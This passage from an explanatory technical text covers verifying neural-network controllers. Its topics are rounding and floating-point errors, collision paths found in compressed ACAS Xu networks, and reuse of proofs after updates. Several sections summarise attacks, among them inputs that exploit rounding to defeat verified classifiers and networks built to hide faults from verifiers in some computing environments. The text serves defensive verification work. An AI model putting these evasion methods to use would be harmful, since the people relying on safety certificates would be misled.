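| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | right, into the drop |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.175 | straight |
| 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.0375 | straight |
| 0.0625 | 0.375 | −0.0375 | straight |

Finer rounding doesn't always give a larger margin. Multiples of 0.25 happen to be safest here because they round w1 down. To be sure in advance, an engineer needs a bound on the error. Rounding to multiples of s moves each weight by at most s/2, so it moves d by at most (s/2)·(|x1| + |x2|), which equals s at this reading. The bound therefore guarantees the same action only for steps below 0.065.

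A shield that stays off wherever a verifier approved the network would not block this turn unless the verifier had checked the rounded weights.

Engineers call this kind of rounding quantization, and it can affect inputs and intermediate results as well as weights. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example with the formula

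max(0, 2·x1 − 3·x2) + max(0, x1 + 4·x2)

and a rule that the output must be at least 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498, exact arithmetic gives 2.745. With only six binary digits after the point, they report 2.6867, which breaks the rule. The weights are whole numbers, so the error can't come from them. Cutting off the surplus digits of the inputs gives almost the published result, 2.6875, whereas rounding the inputs to the nearest available value gives 2.75 and satisfies the rule. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't determine what the program will do.

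### Export, compilation and hardware

Many tools save a trained network in a format called ONNX, which lists the network's layers and weights. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX doesn't specify the order of the arithmetic operations. The order can change the result of a sum because computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, and round after every operation.

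For example, the usual 32-bit floating-point format can't represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. If the program then subtracts 16,777,216, the result is 0. If it subtracts first and adds 1 afterwards, the result is 1. A controller that turns right when this sum is above 0 would go straight in the first case and turn right in the second.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the order of operations depends on the numerical library, the processor and its memory, and the number of inputs processed at once. The order can also change between runs when a processor does many additions in parallel. Replacing the computer or updating a library may therefore change the controller's outputs slightly, even if the weights stay the same.

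Rounding can also change the mathematical properties of a single function. Manino and colleagues show this with SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks apply to the output of each neuron. In exact arithmetic, the result never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 when x increases by 0.000003.

These differences are tiny and usually have no important effect. Manino and colleagues translated published networks into the programming language C and reran known counterexamples, which are inputs that make the network break a safety rule. The violation disappeared in only 2 of 208 unsafe cases, which they dropped. This suggests that translation usually preserves existing faults. It is weaker evidence about whether translation introduces new ones, because they had to rely on earlier verdicts about the ideal network for the cases listed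 as safe.

### Inputs that break a verified network

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for inputs where rounding error matters. They trained two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. A verifier then checked that a given image would keep its class if each pixel changed by at most 0.1 for digits or 2/255 for photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

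They darkened each image until the verifier's claim was only just true, then searched within the permitted changes for an image that the running program would classify differently. For each dataset, they tried 32 images on five implementations of the same network, all included in the PyTorch library. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

| Implementation | Digits, out of 32 | Photographs, out of 32 |
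|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is a faster way of computing the same layer, but it makes larger rounding errors. It accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

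Each implementation has its own harmful inputs because each one rounds differently, which slightly shifts the border between two classes. An image closer to the border than the rounding error may fall on the wrong side in one implementation and on the right side in another. Jia and Rinard therefore had to run a separate search for each implementation.

To use Jia and Rinard's method, an attacker has to know the network's weights, run a verifier on it and run the same implementation as the target. The attacker must also be able to feed exact inputs to the program, which is harder through a camera than through a file. The task is easier if the attacker can also supply the network. In that case, Jia and Rinard also defeated a more conservative verifier, which had certified none of their darkened digits on an ordinary network.

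Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin guarantees nothing unless someone has proved that it exceeds the rounding error of both the verifier and the program. An example of such a margin is verifying changes of up to 0.1 but claiming safety only up to 0.09999.

The size of that error in practice depends on the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked certificates that a formally verified tool had issued for three ordinary image classifiers. With 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only for total changes to the image of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. He found none for any test image at the sizes people normally certify for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3.

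With 16-bit arithmetic, the false certificates appeared at changes of about 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than with 32 bits. This matters for small machines, because hardware built to run networks efficiently often uses 16 or even 8 bits.

Murray then altered the networks' weights to add large internal values that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false at the normal size. For the other two networks, at least 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false. 32-bit rounding is therefore less of a risk for an owner who trains a network in-house than for one who installs a network from an untrusted supplier.

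All these experiments used image classifiers, so they don't measure how often a controller would choose an unsafe action. A controller can also reach a borderline state without an attacker, by moving through the world.

### An aircraft controller compressed into networks

Compression can also mean replacing the controller with a smaller one of a different kind. The designers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, first computed a table of the value of each possible action in millions of situations. The table took up two gigabytes, too much for the aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Together, the networks need 2.4 megabytes.

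A network trained to imitate a table rarely matches it perfectly. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used public software to generate a similar table with 860,672 entries, then trained two networks on it. The smaller network recommended the same action as the table in 96.87 per cent of entries and the larger one in 98.54 per cent, so they differed from the table in about 27,000 and 12,600 entries respectively. Jia and Rinard don't report how many of those differences were dangerous.

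Most studies of the ACAS Xu networks checked one output at a time, for example, whether the system commands a turn when another aircraft approaches from straight ahead. Such a check doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other, because the system gives new advice every second and the aircraft takes time to turn. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, meaning it depends on how the controller and the aircraft affect each other over time.

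Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked this property by working backwards from collisions:

1. They took all situations in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other, and divided them into 1,267,200 small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advice.
2. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
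3. They rounded those earlier situations to a grid, ran the networks on the grid points and kept only the situations in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. They repeated the last two steps until no situations were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system isn't yet active.

The system with rounded inputs is safe if no chain of situations reaches that distance. When a chain did reach it, Bak and Tran replayed the chain with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay ended safely, they repeated the search with a finer grid.

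The first search found a real collision path, usually within a minute. In one case, the system commanded a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, its aircraft was already moving clear of a faster one behind it when the system turned it back into the other's path. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the collision.

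Bak and Tran tested the system under easy conditions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. Sensor noise and pilot delay therefore can't explain the collisions.

Random simulation would have missed many of these paths. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, but only about one per 21 million when the aircraft started at different altitudes. In 150 million equal-altitude encounters, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with it flying at 882 feet per second.

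They also proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes on a large server. It doesn't cover the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second.

The networks came from an early prototype, so the result isn't evidence about any system in service. Bak and Tran didn't run the same search on the original table, so the compression may have introduced the faults or the networks may have learned them from the table. The first collision path may come from the system's limited range, which Bak and Tran suggest extending.

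### Verifying the program itself

Most verifiers prove properties of the ideal network. Szász and colleagues show that such a proof can be correct and still not apply to the installed program. A verifier that calculates a range for each sum gives a valid range for the program if it uses the program's precision, rounding rule and order of operations. If the verifier adds the numbers in a different order, the program's output can fall outside that range.

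Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others. They ran eight well-known verifiers on these networks, and every verifier missed at least two of the four kinds of hidden fault. One kind was not triggered in any of the eight environments they tried, but a different order of addition would trigger it.

These networks were deliberately built to misbehave, so the test shows what the proofs fail to rule out, not how often ordinary networks go wrong. Szász and colleagues offer no working remedy, but they expect that the program will have to perform the same operations in the same order every time, and that the verifier will have to follow that order exactly.

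Some verifiers account for the program's rounding errors. Murray's method calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and requires that much extra margin. With 32-bit arithmetic, it certified at least 98.3 per cent of the correctly classified images that it could certify with exact arithmetic on four of his five image classifiers, and 76.6 per cent on the fifth. With 16-bit arithmetic, it certified nothing. The method also doesn't yet cover specialised processors or code tuned to particular hardware, which may not follow the standard rules for rounding.

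Another approach is to verify the finished C code with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3 per cent and no verdict on the rest.

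| Tool | Correct verdicts | Unsafe programs passed as safe | Safe programs reported as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |

The other four tools each solved fewer than 40. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, but each of PeSCo's ten errors would have led the engineer to accept a faulty program.

The tools did worse on controllers. The collection includes 296 safety rules for three networks trained by reinforcement learning, which balance a pole on a cart, fly an aircraft into formation and dock a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of these cases and the other seven tools solved none, although the networks have only 64 to 256 neurons per layer. Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC, the best tool without errors, solved 162 programs in its 2024 version. Its 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong verdicts,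 and its 2026 version solved 114 with no wrong verdicts.

### Running the program on every input

If a controller has few possible inputs, an engineer can run the installed program on all of them and check each output. The engineer doesn't need a theory of rounding, because the outputs already include any errors the program makes. Manino and colleagues tested single-input networks this way on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3. Two such inputs have far too many combinations to test.

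Jia and Rinard's 2021 paper reduces the number of possible inputs enough to test them all, by adding a step that rounds each input to a grid before it reaches the network. For their aircraft networks, the grid was the original table, which has 860,672 combinations of five inputs. Running every combination on a single processor core took 0.38 seconds for the small network and 0.87 seconds for the large one. An ordinary verifier took 171 seconds to check a single rule for the large network. The rounding step has to stay in the installed program, where it added about 2 per cent to the running time.

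The time this check takes rises steeply with the number of inputs. With 40 values for each of five inputs, there are about 100 million combinations, and checking them all would take 46 seconds at the small network's speed. With ten inputs, it would take almost 150 years. The method therefore suits a controller that receives a few distances, angles and speeds, but not one that receives a camera image.

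The task must also tolerate coarser inputs. In the two-position machine, rounding the readings to whole numbers turns (1.1, 0.9) into (1, 1). Even with the rounded weights, d is then 0 and the machine goes straight. But if the second sensor reports 0.4 at A, the reading is rounded to 0, so the program treats A as B and steers into the drop. Checking every grid point can't reveal this error, because the program's answer for B is correct.

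Finally, the program has to give the same output every time it receives the same input. Jia and Rinard ran their networks on a workstation that processed many inputs at once, while an aircraft would process one situation at a time on different hardware. The hardware and the number of inputs processed together can change the order of operations. An engineer therefore has to repeat the check on the aircraft's own computer, or on an exact simulation of it, with the program running as it will in flight.

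## Verifying an updated network and reusing the earlier proof

Running the installed program on every possible input works only if there are few inputs. Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs because it calculates with whole ranges of numbers. But the calculation can take hours, and the proof applies to only one set of weights. So an owner who often updates a controller needs to know which parts of an old proof are still useful.

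### Bounds for a range of inputs

A verification query checks whether any input in a given set makes a network produce a forbidden output. At position A, the two-position machine ideally reads (1, 1). If each sensor is accurate to within 0.1, the input set contains every pair of readings between 0.9 and 1.1. All values of d above 0 are forbidden outputs because they make the machine turn right, into the drop.

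The simplest method replaces each number in the calculation with its lowest and highest possible values. With the weights (0.7, −0.5), w1·x1 is between 0.63 and 0.77, and w2·x2 is between −0.55 and −0.45. Adding the lowest values and then the highest values shows that d is between 0.08 and 0.32.

| Weights | Lowest d | Highest d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −0.5), original | −1.1 | −0.9 | proved safe |
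| (0.7, −0.5), retrained at B | 0.08 | 0.32 | proved unsafe |
| (0.35, −0.5), retrained more cautiously | −0.235 | −0.065 | proved safe |

The controller with weights (0.7, −0.5) turns into the drop at every reading in the set. The cautious controller passes, but with a much smaller margin than the original. If each reading can be wrong by up to r, the highest d is −1 + r for the original controller and −0.15 + 0.85r for the cautious one. The original therefore tolerates errors of up to 1, and the cautious controller only about 0.18. Both are safe at an error of 0.1, so the owner would miss this difference if they checked only that.

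The query must also use the rounded weights that the machine will run, because rounding 0.35 to 0.5 makes the machine steer into the drop again.

### Splitting a query into cases

The bounds in the table are exact because each reading enters the sum only once. In a network with hidden layers, the same reading can reach the output by several routes, which makes the bounds looser. Suppose the owner replaces the controller with this small network:

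h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

d = h1 + h2 − 0.25

The hidden neurons h1 and h2 use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. At B, where the readings are (1, 0), d is 0.75 and the machine turns right. At A, both hidden neurons are 0, so d is −0.25 and the machine goes straight.

For readings between 0.9 and 1.1, x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.2, so h1 and h2 are each between 0 and 0.2. Setting both to 0.2 gives d = 0.15, so the verifier can't rule out a right turn. But no readings produce this value, because h1 is positive only if x1 is larger than x2, and h2 only if x2 is larger than x1.

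The verifier can solve this by splitting the query into two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, h2 is 0 and d is at most −0.05. If x1 is smaller, h1 is 0 and d is again at most −0.05. These cases cover all the readings, so the network is safe.

Another option is to split the input set. Cutting both ranges at 1.0 gives four smaller boxes, and simple bounds show that d is at most −0.05 in each. Splitting inputs works well for a controller with a few sensors, but for images with thousands of pixels, verifiers usually split on hidden neurons instead.

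Researchers call this alternation of bounding and splitting "branch and bound". If the sign of the input to n neurons is uncertain, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by splitting first where the bounds are expected to improve most. But verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*), so no known method is fast for every network and query.

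### From one decision to the machine's motion

These proofs cover one decision at a time. A closed-loop proof must also account for the machine's motion, which can take the readings outside the verified set.

Reachability analysis checks step by step whether the machine could enter an unsafe state. It starts with the set of possible initial states and bounds the actions the controller could choose in them. A model of the machine then gives a set that contains every possible next state. The analysis repeats this for as many steps as needed, and the machine is safe over that period if none of the sets contains an unsafe state.

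Suppose the two-position machine makes four decisions while passing the drop, and each reading changes by up to 0.03 between decisions when the machine goes straight. The table uses these assumptions for the original controller and the cautious one, neither of which has hidden neurons.

| Decision | Range of each reading | Highest d, original | Highest d, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 to 1.10 | −0.90 | −0.065 |
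| 2 | 0.87 to 1.13 | −0.87 | −0.0395 |
| 3 | 0.84 to 1.16 | −0.84 | −0.014 |
| 4 | 0.81 to 1.19 | −0.81 | 0.0115 |

Both controllers are safe at the first decision, but the analysis proves only the original safe for the whole passage. It doesn't prove that the cautious controller will fall, because the sets may contain states that the machine can't reach, as well as every state that it can. These extra states accumulate over time, which makes long periods hard to verify.

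Bak and Tran's backward search for aircraft collisions was also a closed-loop check.

The ranges in the table depend only on the machine going straight, so if the owner proves that an updated controller also goes straight throughout all four ranges, the old calculation of the motion still applies. This shortcut works when a controller has only a few possible actions. If the controller outputs a steering angle instead, almost any update will change the motion slightly, and the owner has to recalculate the later sets.

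### Reusing the cases

Splitting produces a tree of cases, and finding a good tree takes much of the verifier's time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool, IVAN, that saves the tree from the original network and reuses it to verify the updated one.

In the small network above, the original proof needed three bound calculations, one for the whole input set and one for each of the two cases. After an update, IVAN can start with the two cases. Suppose the update multiplies h1 by 1.1 in the formula for d. The highest d is then −0.03 in the first case and −0.05 in the second, so the network is still safe. If the update multiplies h1 by 1.5 instead, the highest d in the first case is 0.05, and the readings (1.1, 0.9) do make the machine turn right.

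IVAN therefore reuses the tree of cases from the earlier proof but checks each case again with the new weights. If the old tree no longer suits the network, the verifier has to split the cases further and may waste time, but reusing the tree won't cause it to pass an unsafe network.

Ugare and colleagues prove a limit on how large an update to the last layer alone can be before the old cases may stop being sufficient. For a network with one output, the limit is the smallest safety margin in any case divided by the largest output of the last hidden layer. Here the limit is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so the owner can raise the weight on h1 from 1 to 1.25. At 1.25, d reaches 0 and the machine still goes straight.

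IVAN also measures how much each split tightened the bounds in the old proof. It removes splits that helped little and prioritizes those that helped most. In the paper's small example, a proof from scratch took nine bound calculations. Reusing the old tree reduced this to five, and removing an unhelpful split reduced it to three.

The experiments used five image classifiers and the small ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Ugare and colleagues first rounded the weights to 16 or 8 bits. In a separate test on the image classifiers, they changed every weight at random by 2, 5 or 10 per cent. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a verifier starting from scratch, so a number below 1 means IVAN was slower.

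| Network | Neurons | 16 bits | 8 bits | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 300 each | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
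| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

IVAN helped most with difficult queries. One query took 75.54 seconds from scratch but 1.73 seconds with IVAN, which reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy queries gained little or became slightly slower, but they took so little time that this hardly mattered.

Reusing the proof helped less as the changes grew. After a 10 per cent change, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five classifiers. Ugare and colleagues argue that even changing every weight by 2 per cent alters a network more than rounding or fine-tuning usually does. But they didn't test a fine-tuned network, so the speed-up after retraining a controller is uncertain. In the two-position example, retraining at B changed w1 from −0.5 to 0.7, far more than 10 per cent.

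An earlier method by Wei and Liu (2021) verifies networks online as their weights or inputs change. Ugare and colleagues describe it as limited to relatively small networks and changes in the last layer. It is also incomplete, meaning it may fail to decide whether a network is safe.

### Reusing a proof about the later layers

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) describes FANC, an earlier tool from the same group that reuses a different part of the proof. FANC stores "templates", ranges of values at a hidden layer that the verifier has already proved lead to safe outputs. If a new query produces only values within a template, the verifier can stop at that layer.

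In the small network, a template might allow h1 and h2 to take any values between 0 and 0.12. Then d is at most −0.01, so everything in the template is safe. If the sensors are accurate to within 0.05, h1 and h2 are at most 0.1, so they fit inside the template. If an update changes the first neuron to h1 = max(0, 1.01·x1 − x2), its highest value rises to 0.1105. That is still below 0.12, so the verifier doesn't need to calculate d again.

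This saves almost nothing in such a small network, but a deep network may have many layers after the template. If an update changes those later layers, the template may no longer be safe. FANC therefore adjusts each template to the updated network and checks it once before using it for many queries. When a query doesn't fit any template, the ordinary verifier completes the calculation. As with IVAN, an unsuitable template slows verification but doesn't weaken the proof.

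The tests used four image classifiers with 1,400 to 8,960 neurons. On rounded networks, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as the ordinary verifier, with a median of 1.55. For one classifier with 8-bit weights, it gave no speed-up on one kind of query. On pruned networks, which had lost between 10 and 90 per cent of the weights in their fully connected layers, FANC was up to 2.8 times as fast, with a median of 1.48. The speed-ups for individual rounded networks don't include the time to create the templates, so an owner who verifies only one update may save less time.

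FANC's assumptions also limit its use for controllers. It works well for many similar queries about one image, such as whether altering any small patch changes the classification. It gave no overall speed-up when every pixel could change at once, because it then needed too many templates for the number of queries. Sensor noise usually affects all of a controller's inputs at once, so it is more like the case where every pixel can change.

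These proofs covered the rounded weights, but not the rounding errors that the installed program makes as it calculates.

### When sharing proofs takes longer

Templates can also save time when an engineer asks many questions about one unchanged network. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied when this works in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. They tested whether changing a few pixels could alter the classification made by image classifiers with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. They used 750,000 queries for each network, based on ten images.

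The speedup depends on how many queries match a template and how many layers remain after it. In a seven-layer network with a template after layer 3, the verifier skips the last four layers for each matching query. If half of the queries match, it avoids about 29 per cent of the work, which makes it at most 1.4 times as fast. Creating and checking the templates reduces this gain. A later template usually matches more queries but lets the verifier skip fewer layers.

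Das and colleagues first tested the existing approach, which always uses one template at each of the same two early layers. Where templates helped, the verifier ran 1.01 to 1.91 times as fast as it did without them. Where few or no queries matched, it was 1 to 14 per cent slower.

They explain the difference by which neurons are stable. A ReLU neuron is stable for a query if its input has the same sign throughout the range, so it is always on or always off. A template must cover the values from every query it replaces. If different queries make different neurons unstable, all of those neurons are unstable in the template, and its bounds may become too loose to prove anything.

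How a network was trained had a large effect on proof sharing. Networks trained to be easy to verify generally shared more proofs than ordinarily trained ones. For an ordinarily trained network that classified photographs, no queries matched a template, even when the researchers chose the layers automatically.

The paper's tool, FastCert, tests templates on 200 queries per image, then decides which layers to use or whether to use templates at all. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the existing approach. Where templates didn't help, the average slowdown fell from 10.1 to 1.6 per cent.

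These experiments varied the queries but not the weights, so they don't measure how well a proof can be reused after an update. They suggest trying reuse on a small sample before relying on it, since queries may have too little in common for reuse to help even when the network is unchanged, and an update adds another source of variation.

### Facts that expire when the weights change

Elsaleh and colleagues also save work between queries on one network, but using their method unchanged after an update would be unsafe. Their verifier records "conflicts", which are combinations of neuron states that can't occur. In the small network, h1 and h2 can't both be positive, because x1 can't be both larger and smaller than x2. The verifier can record this conflict and skip the combination in later queries.

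Elsaleh and colleagues prove that a conflict remains valid if the network stays the same and no inputs or forbidden outputs are added. For example, when an engineer searches for the largest sensor error that a controller tolerates, conflicts found for errors of up to 0.2 still apply for errors of up to 0.1. Reusing conflicts made verification up to 1.9 times as fast across three kinds of task.

Suppose an update changes the second neuron to h2 = max(0, x2 − x1 + 0.05). With the readings (1.02, 1.00), h1 is 0.02 and h2 is 0.03, so both are positive. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip this case and might miss an unsafe action in it.

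| What the verifier keeps | What it must check after an update | Effect of relying on it without a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Division into cases (IVAN) | Every case with the new weights | The old verdict may be wrong |
| Template (FANC) | The template and whether each query fits it | An unsafe output may pass |
| Conflict | Whether the combination is still impossible | The verifier may skip a real case |

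IVAN and FANC include these checks. The conflict method has no such step for changed weights, because Elsaleh and colleagues designed it for a fixed network. After an update, the engineer has to discard the old conflicts or prove them again.

### Proving that two networks differ only slightly

An engineer can also compare the updated network with the original. If the original has a safety margin of 0.1 for a set of inputs, and a proof shows that the update raises the output by at most 0.05 for those inputs, the updated network is safe for them too. Ugare and colleagues describe two tools for such proofs, ReluDiff and its more scalable successor NeuroDiff, both from 2020. ReluDiff bounds the difference between two networks over a range of inputs and splits the range when the bound is too loose.

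Rounding w1 from 0.35 to 0.375 raises d by 0.025·x1, which is at most 0.0275 for readings up to 1.1. The highest d was −0.065, so it can't rise above −0.0375, and the machine still goes straight at A. Rounding w1 to 0.5 instead can raise d by up to 0.165. The comparison then can't show whether the machine is safe, but a direct check shows that it can turn right.

Comparison can also fail to verify a safe update. Changing the weights from (−0.5, −0.5) to (0.35, −0.5) raises d by up to 0.935, more than the original margin of 0.9, so the comparison can't rule out a right turn, even though d is at most −0.065 by direct calculation. The original controller comes closest to turning right when x1 is 0.9, and the difference between the controllers is largest when x1 is 1.1. The comparison adds these two worst cases, even though x1 can't have both values at once.

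This method therefore works better for small changes such as rounding than for retraining for a new task. The owner has to restrict the comparison to inputs where behaviour should stay the same, because a large difference is harmless at B, where the update is supposed to change the action.

A small difference between the two networks' outputs is also no evidence that the original network was safe. If both networks turn right at A, their outputs may be almost identical whether or not that turn is safe. The comparison therefore has to start from an earlier proof that the original network is safe.

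### Local certificates for connected machines

Some closed-loop proofs avoid calculating a long series of reachable sets. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each machine in a group its own certificate, a function V that measures how far the machine is from its intended state. They use these certificates to prove that a disturbance, such as one car braking, doesn't grow as it passes down a line of vehicles.

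For each vehicle i, the verifier checks that

next Vi ≤ Σj γij·Vj + ψ·disturbance

The sum includes the vehicle itself and the neighbours that affect it, and the weights γij must add up to at most 1 − ε, where 0 < ε < 1. If ε is 0.1 and there is no further disturbance, the largest V in the group falls by at least 10 per cent at every step. If it starts at 10, it falls below 1 within 22 steps, however many vehicles there are. The verifier has to check only one step, but for every state in the permitted range.

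When vehicles join the group, the old certificates can remain valid only if the existing vehicles do not react to the new ones, as in a line where each vehicle responds only to the one in front. Zhou and colleagues tested this in simulation by adding five vehicles to a verified group of five, and one drone to a verified group of three.

| Time in seconds | Vehicles, from scratch | Vehicles, with reuse | Drones, from scratch | Drones, with reuse |
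|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1,632 | 1,592 | 200 | 251 |
| Verification | 236 | 61 | 505 | 108 |
| Total | 1,868 | 1,653 | 706 | 360 |

For the vehicles, verification took about a quarter as long as it did from scratch, but the total time fell by only 12 per cent because most of it was spent on retraining. These figures are averages of three runs, and the total time from scratch had a standard deviation of 227 seconds, so the overall saving is uncertain. The saving was larger for the drones because verification made up more of the total time.

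The experiment measures reuse when a group grows, not when a controller's weights change, but the formula suggests a way to handle such an update. Each vehicle's condition includes its own controller and its neighbours' certificates, but not its neighbours' controllers. If an owner retrains one vehicle's controller and keeps all the certificates, only that vehicle's condition needs a new check. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. If the check fails, the vehicle needs a new certificate, which may also affect the conditions for vehicles that respond to it.

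The method requires an extra margin to allow for errors in the learned model of the machines. To calculate it, the engineer must know how sharply the real machine's behaviour can change between measured states. The proof concerns the growth of disturbances, so it doesn't by itself show that the vehicles never collide.

### How large a network can be verified

None of the image classifiers in these studies had more than 10,000 neurons. The aircraft networks that IVAN verified came from the benchmarks of an international verification competition, but each had only 300 neurons. Networks that control robots from camera images, such as OpenVLA, are far larger.

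Verification can be difficult even when the networks are small. Zhou and colleagues used three-layer networks with 64 neurons in each hidden layer for their certificates and controllers, but training and verifying a group of six drones from scratch didn't finish within four hours. When they checked only one representative of each set of equivalent drones, the process took about 20 minutes for either 6 or 20 drones. This works only if the equivalent drones have the same dynamics and use the same controller.

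Faster verifiers often leave more queries undecided. In one of Das and colleagues' tests, a verifier that used simple intervals proved 13 per cent of the queries about an ordinary photograph classifier, while a more precise method proved 54 per cent. For another classifier of the same kind of photographs, specially trained to resist altered patches, the interval verifier proved 98.9 per cent and the more precise method 97.6 per cent. The remaining queries were undecided, so they don't show that the networks were unsafe.

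Ugare, Singh and Misailovic tested FANC only on networks trained to resist altered inputs, because verification usually failed on ordinary networks even before an update. Reusing an old proof can shorten the next one, but it helps little if the verifier couldn't complete the first. An owner who plans to verify every update may therefore have to choose a smaller network and train it for verification from the start.

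## Restricting updates to a region already proved safe

Reusing an old proof shortens the check after each update, but the owner still has to wait for that check before using the new weights. An engineer can instead prove that every choice of weights in a region is safe, then restrict retraining to that region. The owner can then retrain the network any number of times without a new proof for the old hazard. Such a region is called a certified parameter region, though some papers call it a locally invariant domain or a Rashomon set.

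### A box of safe weights

The simplest region for the two-position machine is a box around its original weights, both of which are −0.5. Retraining may move w1 by up to a1 in either direction and w2 by up to a2. At A, d is w1 + w2, so its highest value in the box is

−1 + a1 + a2

If a1 + a2 is below 1, every controller in the box goes straight at A. At B, d equals w1, and its highest value is −0.5 + a1, so a controller in the box can turn right there only if a1 is above 0.5.

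| Half-widths (a1, a2) | Area of the box | Highest d at A | Highest d at B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.49) | 0.96 | −0.02 | −0.01 | safe, but can't learn to turn right at B |
| (0.85, 0.10) | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.35 | safe, and can learn to turn right at B |
| (1.20, 0.10) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.70 | not safe at A |

The first box is almost three times as large as the second but useless for the new task. The second mostly allows changes to w1, the only weight that matters at B.

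Suppose the owner picks the second box and repeats the retraining at B that led to a fall. Training again pushes w1 towards 0.7, but after each step the program moves any weight outside the box back to the nearest limit, so w1 stops at 0.35 while w2 stays at −0.5. These weights give the cautious controller from the earlier examples, which is safe at A.

A box can also exclude good solutions. The weights (0.7, −1.7) work in both positions, but retraining can't reach them without leaving the box. At A, every pair of weights whose sum is below 0 is safe, and a box around the old weights covers only a small part of the safe region.

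### Computing a region for a larger network

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give a general method. The engineer picks a score φ(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a network with weights θ handles an input x with the correct answer y, and a limit δ. A connected set T that contains the current weights is a certified region if

average of φ(θ, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ in T

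The average covers all inputs of the old task. In the experiments, φ is one minus accuracy, so δ limits the share of wrong answers.

If the current network meets the limit, a region containing only that network's weights satisfies this definition but allows no updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest region that does. Finding it is intractable for arbitrary shapes, so they consider only simple ones, mainly boxes.

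The method checks a box by calculating interval bounds, as a verifier does for noisy sensors, but with ranges for the weights instead of the inputs. From the second layer on, both the weights and the incoming values are ranges. The calculation takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

The search widens the box but applies a penalty whenever the worst-case score exceeds δ. The penalty grows while the score is above δ and shrinks while it is below. Because the search can end with the score slightly above δ, a final calculation checks the finished box. The search requires a score that changes smoothly, so it uses the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, while the final check uses the actual accuracy.

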